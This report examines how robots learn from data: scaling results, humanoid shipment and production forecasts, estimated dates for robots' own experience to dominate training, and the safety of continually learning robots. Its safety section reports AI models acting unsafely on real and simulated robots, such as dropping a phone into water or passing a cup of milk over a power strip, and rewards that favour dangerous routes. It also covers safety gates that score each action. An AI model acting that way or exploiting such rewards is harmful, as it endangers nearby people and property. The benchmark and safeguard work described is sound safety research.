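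The most informative measurements come from *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the research team at the robot maker AgiBot. It describes a model that predicts how the scene should change and then works out the movements that would cause the change. The team trained the model on four amounts of data, more than half of it from one type of robot, the G1-OP. They then tested it on 100 short tasks, with new objects and surroundings and no task-specific training, running each task ten times on each of two types of robot.

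| Training data | Success on G1-OP | Success on G2-90D |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

Less than 2 percent of the data came from the G2-90D, so it must have benefited from data recorded on other robots. This is encouraging for efforts to pool data from different machines.

### An extrapolation to 99 percent

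How much more data would the G1-OP need to fail only 1 percent of the time? Its failure rate fell from 82.9 to 55.9 percent as the data grew a hundredfold. If failures follow a power law without a floor, the exponent is

α = ln(82.9 / 55.9) / ln(30,000 / 300) ≈ 0.086

Over the last step alone, from 5,000 to 30,000 hours, it is about 0.147, close to the average that Sartor and Thompson found for unfamiliar tasks. Getting from 55.9 percent to 1 percent would then multiply the data by

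(55.9 / 1)^(1/α)

which is about 10²⁰ with the first exponent and 10¹² with the second. Even with the second, a billion robots would have to record day and night for about 3,000 years.

This is absurd as a forecast, and a different curve gives a very different answer. The AgiBot team also compared skills using the log-odds of success, ln(success / failure). Skills with ten times as much training data scored 1.94 higher on this scale. Raising the success rate from the average of 44.1 percent to 99 percent is an increase of 4.83. At 1.94 per tenfold increase in data, the robot would need about 310 times as much data to get there.

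| Curve | Fitted to | Data needed, as a multiple of 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | First and last amounts | 10²⁰ |
| Power law | Last step only | 10¹² |
| Log-odds | First and last amounts | 16 million |
| Log-odds | Last step only | 120,000 |
| Log-odds | Differences between skills | 310 |

All five rows come from the same experiment. The estimate from the last row is about 9 million hours, close to the Chinese estimate of ten million, but it is probably the least reliable. It compares different skills instead of following one skill as its data grows, and robot companies may have collected more data on skills that are easier for robots.

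The experiment also wasn't designed for this purpose. Each model trained until it had gone through its data once or reached the limit of the computing budget, so the amount of computation differed between runs. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, or the model with the most data may have stopped too early to benefit fully from it. Even the 300-hour model had earlier training, because all four models started from the same two parts, one pretrained on 39,000 hours of video with instructions and the other on 32,000 hours of recorded robot movements. This pretraining probably makes the curve flatter than it would be for models trained from scratch.

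The average also combines success at new tasks with better reliability at tasks the robot could already do. With 300 hours of data, the G1-OP succeeded at least once at 39 of the 100 tasks, and with 30,000 hours, at 76. Part of the increase in the average therefore came from new tasks, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a robot goes from 90 to 99 percent success on a task it can already do.

Still, even in the most optimistic row, robots would need hundreds of times more data. If this trend holds, broad pretraining alone won't make them reliable any time soon. The robots that reached 97 to 99 percent got there through further training on the task itself, often using data from their own attempts.

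### Why the last millimetres cost so much

Some tasks need far more data than others because they leave less room for error. Xu and colleagues measured this by having a simulated robot arm insert a square peg into a hole. Simulation let them change only the size of the hole, and they varied the gap between peg and hole from 10 to 4 millimetres. They trained separate policies on different numbers of successful demonstrations and tested each policy hundreds of times.

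At every gap size, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent dropped from 0.72 at 10 millimetres to 0.49 at 6 and 0.19 at 4. To halve its failure rate, the robot needed about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with the widest gap and about 38 times as many with the narrowest.

For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues fitted the number of demonstrations N with

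log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the gap, and c is the smallest gap the system could ever manage. The constants m and n depend on the task and the success rate. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its constants are consistent with one another only in base 2. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, and N grows even faster. With the team's numbers for 90 percent success (m = 28.6 and c = 2.35 millimetres), narrowing the gap from 10 to 9 millimetres takes about 1.5 times as many demonstrations, while narrowing it from 5 to 4 takes about 90 times as many. The separate curves for the 5 and 4 millimetre gaps give a factor closer to 130. Much of this is extrapolation, so the exact factor is uncertain, but both calculations show a steep rise.

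The limit can be moved, though, and more data isn't what moves it:

| Change to the system | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.35 mm |
| Remove the camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| Use more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Vary the scene less | 1.00 mm |

The third row is the most surprising, because the policies learned more from the demonstrator that failed more often. The original demonstrator, a program, paused at the hole to correct its alignment and succeeded about 98 percent of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. The more direct one went straight in and succeeded only about half the time. The policies trained only on successful attempts, and they probably learned less from the original style because the pauses made it unclear what to do next.

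These results support Goldberg's case for engineering, because a better camera or a simpler workspace can help more than a huge number of extra recordings. They also help explain why Brooks worries about touch. A sensor that measures how the peg meets the hole might lower the limit further, although the study didn't test one. The study also covered only imitation, so it doesn't show whether a robot that practises inserting pegs faces the same steep rise.

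### Variety and quality against volume

The *GE-Act 2.0* results show that a total number of hours can be misleading. The training data contained 824 hours of wiping and 65 hours of sweeping, which involve similar movements. The G1-OP, one of the two robots tested, succeeded at wiping 77 percent of the time and at sweeping 3 percent. Neither robot worked a zip in 240 trials, and the data contained only 16 hours of zips. Another 30,000 hours of wiping would probably do little to improve that result. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between hours of training and success was 0.80, but stacking had a much lower success rate than passing objects from hand to hand despite having more data.

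Ma and colleagues tested variety more directly, with human video. Success in unfamiliar scenes rose faster when the added hours also covered more tasks and places than when they came from the same range. This favors data from people, who already work in millions of different homes and workshops, over data from a robot fleet that folds the same box all day, even if the fleet produces an enormous number of hours.

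How the training data is labeled also matters. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared two ways of turning human video into training data, with 60 real-robot trials for each result. One used estimated hand movements, and the other used action labels that a separate model had learned to infer from the video.

| Human video | Hand-movement labels | Learned labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 hours | 58% | 63% |
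| 3,000 hours | 75% | 80% |
| 5,000 hours | 55% | 85% |

With hand-movement labels, adding the last 2,000 hours of data erased the whole gain. Most of that drop came from one task with a cup, where success fell from 20 out of 20 to 8 out of 20, so it may reflect that task more than hand tracking in general. Still, the result is a warning that a larger dataset can make a robot worse.

Generalist concluded from its tests that data quality and variety matter more than volume. It trained models on eight datasets from outside partners, some built around specific tasks and some in which people could do anything they liked. The models' prediction errors differed by less than 5 percent. A mixture of two of the datasets gave a larger error than either alone, but it scored best or nearly best on a second measure that also accounts for how varied the model's proposed movements are. The company thinks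 such variety can help with later reinforcement learning, because the robot has more options to try. But it doesn't give the sizes of the datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much volume mattered.

### Which view the measurements favour

GEN-0 and *EgoScale* give good support to the view that people will supply most of the data. Both show that adding recordings of people keeps improving robots, even at amounts well beyond the robot data that most companies have. The *UniWAM* result gives conditional support, since human video helped only once there was enough data overall.

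LingBot-VLA and *GE-Act 2.0* favour robot data, because success kept rising as more of it was added. Wu and colleagues also found that a rival model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, succeeded 14 percent of the time on one type of robot and between 3 and 7 percent on three others. They attributed the difference to the amount of data from the first robot in the model's training. Teleoperation can also supply such data, so these results don't yet favour robots learning from their own work. But part of *GE-Act 2.0* can learn from failed attempts and from recordings of robots in use without anyone labelling them, which would make a working fleet's data easier to use.

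None of these studies varied the amount of simulated practice, so they can't show what effect it has. The sceptics can point to the low success rates on unfamiliar tasks and the large amount of data that precision requires. They have less support for the idea that robots need as much data as language models, since the same measurements are compatible with anything from millions of hours to more than anyone could collect.

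The amount of data per task may matter more than the total. GEN-0 reached its best results, up to 99 percent on some tasks, only when trained on all the pretraining data and all of the more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Five months later, GEN-1 reached that level with about an hour of robot data per task, though the improvement did not come from more pretraining data alone. Larger models of text and images may further reduce the data needed per task. In a simulated test with five demonstrations per task, *ScaleVLA* reports 77 percent success with a 552-billion-parameter model and 39 percent with a 2-billion-parameter one, although the gap generally narrowed with more demonstrations.

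Recordings of people could remain most of the training data for a long time if an hour per task is enough for most jobs. But if demanding jobs still take hundreds of hours each, as phone packaging did for the 96 robots, much of the data will have to come from robots at work.

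## How fast robot experience could grow, and by when

Robots at work can supply hundreds of hours per task only if enough of them have useful jobs and their makers keep the recordings. People are also adding to their own recordings, so the date of the transition depends on how fast the robots' recordings grow compared with people's.

### Hours from people and training centres

Generalist's dataset grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to over 500,000 in April 2026, an increase of about 11,000 hours a week. At that pace, the company would have more than 900,000 hours by the end of 2026. The hours used to train GEN-1 came from people wearing devices, so this kind of growth delays the transition.

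China is building training centres where people steer robots through household, warehouse and laboratory tasks. China Youth Daily reports that over 70 were in use by June 2026, with more than 40 others planned or under construction. A Beijing centre with around a hundred robots can produce 180,000 hours of data a year, or about six hours a day per robot over 300 days. It has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of high-quality data to outside customers. Capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much usable data reaches developers, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the centre also uses data for its own robots.

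The 70 centres would produce 12.6 million hours a year if they all matched Beijing's capacity, but they almost certainly don't. A 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that many centres duplicate one another's tasks and that their real output is limited.

The Beijing centre plans to reach a million hours of high-value data, but the newspaper gives no date. DYNA-2 has already trained on more than a million hours, though on video of people.

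These centres mostly record teleoperation, which doesn't count towards the transition either. Shi Mingwei of the Beijing centre told the newspaper that tasks arranged by staff can solve only a small number of problems, and that robots will have to go into real workplaces to learn skills that work everywhere.

### How many humanoids companies shipped in 2026

Humanoids are only one kind of robot that can handle objects, but their numbers are growing fastest. Sources disagree on how many there are. According to China Youth Daily, China shipped over 40,000 in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) cites the market research firm Counterpoint's figure of just over 38,000 for the whole world in the first nine months.

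The higher figure comes from an industry report that Zhang Feng of the Chinese Institute of Electronics presented at a robot conference in August, according to 第一财经's *今年上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超4万台 全球占比提升至97%* (2026). The article doesn't give the report's definitions of a humanoid or a shipment. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the same six months. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives further counts from a research firm and a Chinese industry alliance, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives one from the research firm IDC.

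| Who counted | Robots covered | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Chinese Institute of Electronics | China | Over 40,000 |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. IDC includes "semi-human" designs (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*), but Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes and robots that makers keep for their own use (Global Times, 2026, *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*). A count that included every prototype, wheeled model and robot in a maker's own training centre would be much higher.

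But the counts differ even for single companies. IDC counts roughly 5,000 Unitree humanoids in the half-year, while Counterpoint counts more than 7,000. We use Counterpoint's figures below because they also show what the robots are for, and we treat them as uncertain by about a factor of two.

Most of these robots don't do physical work. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection, 19 percent to serving and guiding people, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics. IDC's breakdown is similar, with about 69 percent going to places like laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. By contrast, TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a Smart Analytics Global estimate that puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent,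 though "commercial" may include robots rented out to dance at events. DIGITIMES reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public places.

### How quickly factories could build more

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide. Companies made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Companies also made about 570,000 robotic arms, a much older product whose output doubles about every eight years.

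Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They look first at earlier surges in demand. American fighter-plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of about 2.2. For Soviet tanks, it rose by a factor of about 1.4. Denain and Rivière use these two factors as their range, though they also found a larger one for American synthetic rubber (4.65) and a smaller one for drones during the war in Ukraine (1.2).

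To apply this to humanoids, they assume that by the end of 2027 output is about 200,000 a year and doubles every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If demand then surges, the low end of the range gives

2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5-fold growth a year

and three years of that multiplies output by about 43, to nearly 9 million humanoids a year. The high end gives over 30 million. The study rounds this to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

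The paper also considers whether factories and parts could keep up. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. The paper estimates that building a robot factory with unlimited money would take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant could take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoids a year would need floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

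This estimate of floor space may be too low. It assumes that Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon can reach 60 percent of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but the factory currently makes 150 to 500. At 500 a year, the same floor space would produce only a twelfth as many robots as the study assumes. Agility may lack customers, though, so the low output doesn't prove that the factory couldn't make more.

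Among parts, the tightest limit is the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million reducers of the planetary type each year, and the study's typical humanoid uses six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about 30 times the 2025 output, but only if robot makers get the entire supply. Elaborate hands would lower the limit. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and the study estimates that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. However, reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and the study projects that their output will at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand.

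Given these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. All of these figures assume that robots become good at most manual work by the end of 2027, but the study leaves open whether that will happen.

### From robots to usable hours

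A simple formula turns a number of robots into a number of training hours:

usable hours per year = robots × hours worked per day × days per year × share of hours kept for training

With 100,000 robots that work eight hours a day on 300 days, and a tenth of the recordings kept, this gives

100,000 × 8 × 300 × 0.1 = 24 million hours a year

That is about 24 times as much as DYNA-2's human video, and more than twice the Chinese estimate of what robots need. A fleet of this size should be possible soon. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that more than 100,000 humanoids in total will have been installed by 2027.

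| Change to the starting case | Usable hours a year |
|---|---|
| None | 24 million |
| 200,000 robots | 48 million |
| 50,000 robots | 12 million |
| 350 working days | 28 million |
| 20 hours of work a day | 60 million |
| 1 hour of work a day | 3 million |
| Half of the recordings kept | 120 million |
| 1 percent of the recordings kept | 2.4 million |
| Only 18 percent of the robots do physical work | 4.3 million |

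The formula multiplies its factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the total, and the most uncertain factors add the most uncertainty to the total. Robot counts differ by about a factor of two, while working time could plausibly vary by a factor of 20 and the share of usable recordings by a factor of 50.

Today's humanoids do little useful work because, as Denain and Rivière write, most of them can't do much of it. The 18 percent in the table is the combined share of manufacturing and logistics in Counterpoint's figures. A robot that waves at customers for eight hours may record almost no data about how to pick things up.

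An existing fleet illustrates the problem. The service-robot maker KEENON claims to have deployed more than 100,000 robots worldwide, as many as in the starting case, but these specialised machines mostly deliver and clean. When one rolls a tray of food to a table, a waiter still lifts the plates.

The share of recordings worth keeping is harder to estimate, and the 10 percent above is only a guess. A robot that folds the same box for a year produces 2,400 hours of recordings, but the last thousand hours probably add little to what the first thousand captured. Customers may also refuse to let cameras in their homes or factories send video to the robot's maker. But a company could keep nearly everything from a robot that has just started an unfamiliar job, because most of what it records is new.

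### Early, middle and late dates

No one has published a forecast of when robots' own experience will make up most of the training data, so the dates below are our estimates. They depend on how much data a single leading company can gather, because competitors rarely share theirs.

We assume that a leading company will have a million hours of human-recorded and teleoperated data at the end of 2026 and will add another million each year, nearly twice Generalist's recent pace. We also assume that its robots will start to supply autonomous experience in 2027, and that every hour kept will go into training. We allow one more year for the data to reach a finished model.

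| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots doing physical work in 2027 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly growth of this fleet | 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Hours kept per robot per year | 240 (10%) | 120 (5%) | 24 (1%) |
| Year when autonomous hours pass all others | 2028 | 2031 | 2041 |
| Robots needed by then | 15,000 | 32,000 | 292,000 |
| Transition | 2029 | 2032 | 2042 |

In the middle case, for example, the robots supply 240,000 hours in 2027, and the annual figure doubles every year after that. By the end of 2031 they have supplied 7.4 million hours in total, compared with 6 million from people.

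The starting numbers come from 2026 shipments. According to Counterpoint Research, AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year. If 18 percent of them went to factories and warehouses, the same share as in the whole market, that would be about 1,750 robots, close to the middle case. The early case requires roughly the 5,000 industrial humanoids that UBTECH, another Chinese maker, currently plans to ship this year. Both cases assume that the robots mostly act on their own and send their recordings back, which is optimistic for 2027.

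Today's supply of reducers would allow 500,000 robots a year, more than even the late case needs in total. The usable share of robot hours matters more than the number of robots. In the middle case, halving the starting fleet delays the transition by one year, while keeping 1 percent of the hours instead of 5 percent delays it by three.

The result is even more sensitive to how fast people record data. If human-recorded and teleoperated data doubled every year instead of growing by a million hours, the middle fleet's data would never catch up and would stay below a fifth of the total. Doubling would soon become expensive, since it would mean about 32 million hours by the end of 2031. But Generalist nearly doubled its data in five months, so a few more years of rapid growth are quite possible.

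The table also leaves out simulated practice, which could delay or prevent the transition. We therefore think 2032 is a reasonable middle date if robots do come to learn mainly from their own work, but that doesn't mean they will probably do so by then.

### What the published forecasts cover

Forecasts of humanoid shipments have mostly been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 shipments for 2030, but Counterpoint counted more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 14,000 to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000. IDC raised its 2030 forecast from just over 510,000 in April, according to its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), to more than 750,000 by September.

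Companies' own targets have been less accurate, and too high rather than too low. Agility's factory was meant to produce 10,000 robots a year but makes at most 500. UBTECH raised its 2026 target from 2,000 to 3,000 industrial humanoids to 5,000, although it had delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds by the middle of the year. China's industry ministry expects the country to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026, about twice as many as Counterpoint expects companies to ship worldwide.

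Longer-term forecasts differ. Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million shipments a year by 2035 (Gizmochina, 2026), while Berg Insight, another research firm, expects 26 million a year by 2040 (AZoRobotics, 2026). Buying a robot doesn't guarantee that it will work, so even an accurate shipment forecast would be a poor guide to hours of experience.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus comes closer to robot learning. It is whether a general-purpose robot "capable of learning new tasks via video" will be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, its 112 forecasters put the chance at 74 percent, up from 45 percent in October 2025. Much depends on what counts as general-purpose, since many robots already cost less than $20,000 and GEN-1.5 can attempt a short task after one recorded demonstration. A yes would favor the view that recordings of people are enough over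 the view that robots must learn from their own work.

In October 2025, 23 forecasters on another question, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), expected 3.47 million humanoid robots to be sold for household tasks before 2031. This looks too high compared with the industry forecasts. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year, from 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's 750,000 in 2030, the total for all uses would be about 1.5 million.

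The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI researchers, economists and other specialists. In 2025, its median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024. The panellists also predicted what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress by 2030. People often misquote the result, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. It isn't a probability, because a panellist could be almost certain that 23 percent of colleagues would choose that scenario.

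### If robots build robots

The dates above assume that human engineers and workers do most of the building. In a faster scenario, advanced AI designs better robots and runs the factories, robots do the manual work, and each generation helps build a larger one. The research organisation Forethought calls this an "industrial explosion". Starting from a million capable robots, there would be 32 million after five years if their number doubled every year, or about a billion if it doubled every six months.

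Denain and Rivière take the idea seriously but mostly leave it out of their projections. They expect the effect to become important only after many capable robots are at work, and then to shorten the later stages of growth. Robotic arms already help make other robots. Tesla and the American humanoid maker Figure plan to use robots on their production lines, according to Counterpoint.

However, production would speed up little if robots took over only final assembly. The study estimates that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run factories producing 10 million humanoids a year, or at least 83 robots per worker, so assembly labour is hardly the bottleneck. To speed up production much, robots would also have to build the factories, make the reducers and the machines that cut them, and perhaps mine the metal. The whole chain can grow only as fast as its slowest part, and American synthetic rubber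 production took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with wartime funding.

A believer in the fast case could answer that advanced AI would design around the parts that are slowest to produce. This has some support, because good software has already let robots with simple grippers do precise work, and simpler hands need fewer reducers. AI could also plan factories and find faults far more quickly than human engineers do. But the first robots must be skilled enough to be useful in a factory before the explosion can begin.

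An industrial explosion could help or hinder the transition to learning mostly from the physical world. Ten million working robots, with a tenth of their hours kept, would record 2.4 billion hours a year, nearly three times Goldberg's 876 million. But an AI capable of running an industrial explosion might also build far better simulators or find ways to learn from much less data. Robots could then become numerous and skilled while their own experience remained a small part of what they learned from.

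## Whether a robot that keeps learning can be kept safe

A fleet of robots that supplied most of its own training data would make mistakes with real objects, often near people. Factories have mostly kept robots safe by fencing them off and having them repeat movements that engineers had already tested. Robots that need varied experience can't stay behind fences forever, and their movements change with every update.

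### How trial and error changes the hazards

The most direct hazard is that a robot can cause harm while trying something new. If it tries a new grip on a full cup, it may drop the cup, and nobody can be sure beforehand. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled real robots, acted unsafely and even damaged hardware. Astra wasn't learning from those attempts, but a policy that explores new movements could do similar damage.

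A reward can also leave out damage. Learning While Deploying gives one point for finishing the task and nothing else, so a robot that knocks a bottle off the shelf while restocking can still earn the point. Recap takes away a point for each time step. A robot might be able to carry a box around a worker in 400 steps or swing it past the worker's face in 300. If the box arrives intact both times, the careful route scores −400 and the dangerous one −300, so training favours the dangerous route unless the person judging the attempts marks it as a failure.

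Robots sometimes do things that nobody demonstrated. GEN-1, for example, has shaken a bag to settle an object inside it and reached for things as they fell. Catching a falling sponge is useful, but grabbing at a falling knife beside someone's hand could injure them. Generalist concedes that such improvisation can be a liability, and thinks that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do.

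Updates make earlier safety tests out of date. In Learning While Deploying, the policy changed so often that a test at the start of the run would have covered a policy no robot was using by the end. An update can also make the policy worse, as happened when the phone-packaging robots copied all of the fleet's successes equally.

A shared policy also gives every robot the same faults. Waymo's recall over flooded roads, for example, covered thousands of robotaxis. A bad update could make ten thousand robots break things in the same week, whereas a careless worker breaks things in only one kitchen.

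### Why learning can also make robots safer

Supporters of fleet learning can reply that a frozen policy also has faults, and that it keeps them permanently. Practice reduced failures in both Recap and the 96-robot study. Repairs also spread as fast as faults. When one person learns not to stack glasses on a wet tray, their colleagues still have to learn it for themselves, but if one robot learns it, the whole fleet could have the lesson by the next morning.

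This argument is strong for failures that are frequent and that someone records. Dropped lids are common enough to learn from, but crushed fingers should never be, so a fleet would have to learn about them from near misses that a person or sensor noticed. A fleet could therefore become much better at its job while its rarest and worst accidents stayed just as likely.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

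The oldest safeguards limit what any movement can do, whichever policy chose it. A robot can have a maximum force, or it can slow down and stop as people approach. The standard ISO 13855 calculates how far from the hazard a sensor has to detect someone:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which people approach, usually 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time the machine needs to detect a person and stop, and C is an allowance for someone reaching past the sensor. Without C, a robot that needs half a second must detect people 0.8 metres away, and one that needs 1.5 seconds must detect them 2.4 metres away.

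A program can also adjust the limit continuously. One common method, the control barrier function, checks every command before it reaches the motors. In a simple version, the robot may approach a person no faster than

v = α × (d − d_min)

where d is the distance between them and d_min is the closest the robot may come. With α = 1 per second and a minimum of 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, at 0.2 from 0.7 metres away, and not at all from half a metre. The check doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it still applies after an update.

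*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a related filter on a physical Unitree G1. A person in a virtual-reality headset steered the robot to one of two neighbouring safety switches on a wall. The robot stands in a slightly different place on each visit, so the filter has to set its limits from the robot's camera images. It corrects unsafe commands and stops the hand from moving towards the wrong switch, and the operator can't restart that movement by repeating the same command. Such a filter could presumably correct a learned policy too, but it protects only what engineers have specified.

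Zhu and colleagues point out that methods like these cover only hazards that engineers can describe in advance as positions, speeds or forces. In their tests, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Both movements could have been slow, gentle and free of collisions, so these methods might not have prevented them.

A cap on motor force doesn't help when a robot falls over, either. If a 60-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases

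60 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 410 joules

which is about the energy of a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from six metres.

### Why a balancing robot cannot simply be switched off

Many robots have a second, much simpler computer that runs a fixed safety program. It reads the emergency stop and the sensors that detect people, and it can halt the machine regardless of what the learned policy commands. Updating the policy does not change this computer, so earlier tests of it remain valid.

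With an ordinary robot arm, the safety computer only has to cut the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't work for a humanoid, because a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop safely, the robot has to stand still, which requires working motors and balance software. This is especially hard in the middle of a step, when only one foot is on the ground.

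Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a small work area around a Unitree G1, with a light curtain that detects anyone who steps through the open side. Certified parts can detect the person and determine that the robot must stop. In a comparable Siemens system with a conventional emergency stop, those two stages together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. The team could not give a failure rate for the G1's reaction, which depends on balance software on a computer without a safety rating.

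Agility Robotics had this problem with its humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version had its safety controller outside the robot, so Digit would fall if communication failed. Agility then moved the controller on board and added a controlled stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has halted safely. But it still kept every Digit at customers' sites behind barriers.

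In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Agility executive Daniel Diez said a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, then stops or sits down if necessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Kneeling probably helps, because a kneeling robot is more stable and doesn't have as far to fall.

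Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models worked behind barriers, so this record is weak evidence of how safe Digit 5 will be next to people. The safety system now also depends on AI to detect people. If the AI misses someone, nothing will trigger the stop, however reliable it is. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots.

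### Learning under a safety constraint

Developers can also include safety in the training itself. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best average reward R whose average cost C stays below a limit d:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The cost might be 1 for every near miss. A common way to train such a policy is to maximise R − λC, raising λ while the average cost is too high. If swinging the box past the worker's face counts as one near miss, that route scores −300 − λ. Once λ is greater than 100, the careful route scores higher, at −400.

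This deals with the reward error, but only for damage that someone thought to count. The limit also applies to an average, so if d is 0.01, the phone-packaging fleet could have 98 near misses in its 9,834 attempts and still meet it. And the robots have to cause some near misses before they can learn which movements lead to them. Much of this early practice could happen in simulation, because a simulator can register that an arm has hit someone without accurate contact forces.

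### Testing a robot's judgement

Developers can write rules for hazards that involve judgement, such as phones and water, and test whether a model follows them. The best-known tests are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second version, which is based partly on American hospital records of injuries. Some questions describe a scene in words and ask which injury is most likely. Others show a picture, state the robot's limits, for example that it can't lift more than 20 kilograms, and ask the model to point to objects the robot can safely handle. A third set shows videos of accidents and asks for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury.

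The leading models of September 2025 correctly named the likely injury 92 percent of the time on average. They did much worse when applying a robot's limits to a picture, breaking them in 39 to 75 percent of cases. In the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the right moment 56 percent of the time. Jindal and colleagues found that more reasoning time and special training both reduced the errors.

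Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and passes each step to a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic alongside it, a test of whether the planner refuses unsafe steps, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

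These are Google's own results, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) still forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. Such tests also leave out some of what matters on a real robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that current benchmarks for timely reactions don't measure the whole delay on a physical machine.

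Zhu and colleagues tested actions instead of answers. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. In one, the user has the robot move a pan onto a wooden board and later asks the robot to hand it to them, although the pan has been on the heat. In another, a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. Six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had harm rates from 9 to 77 percent. We should expect much lower rates in ordinary work, because every task in the benchmark contains a trap and the rates include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

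The team then added three checks, which it calls gates. The first reviews the user's request, the second each planned action, and the third each step that is hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. At each gate, a separate AI model uses the camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold. One general-purpose model was too slow, taking about 20 seconds per check when a task needed at least ten checks, so the team used models that only give scores.

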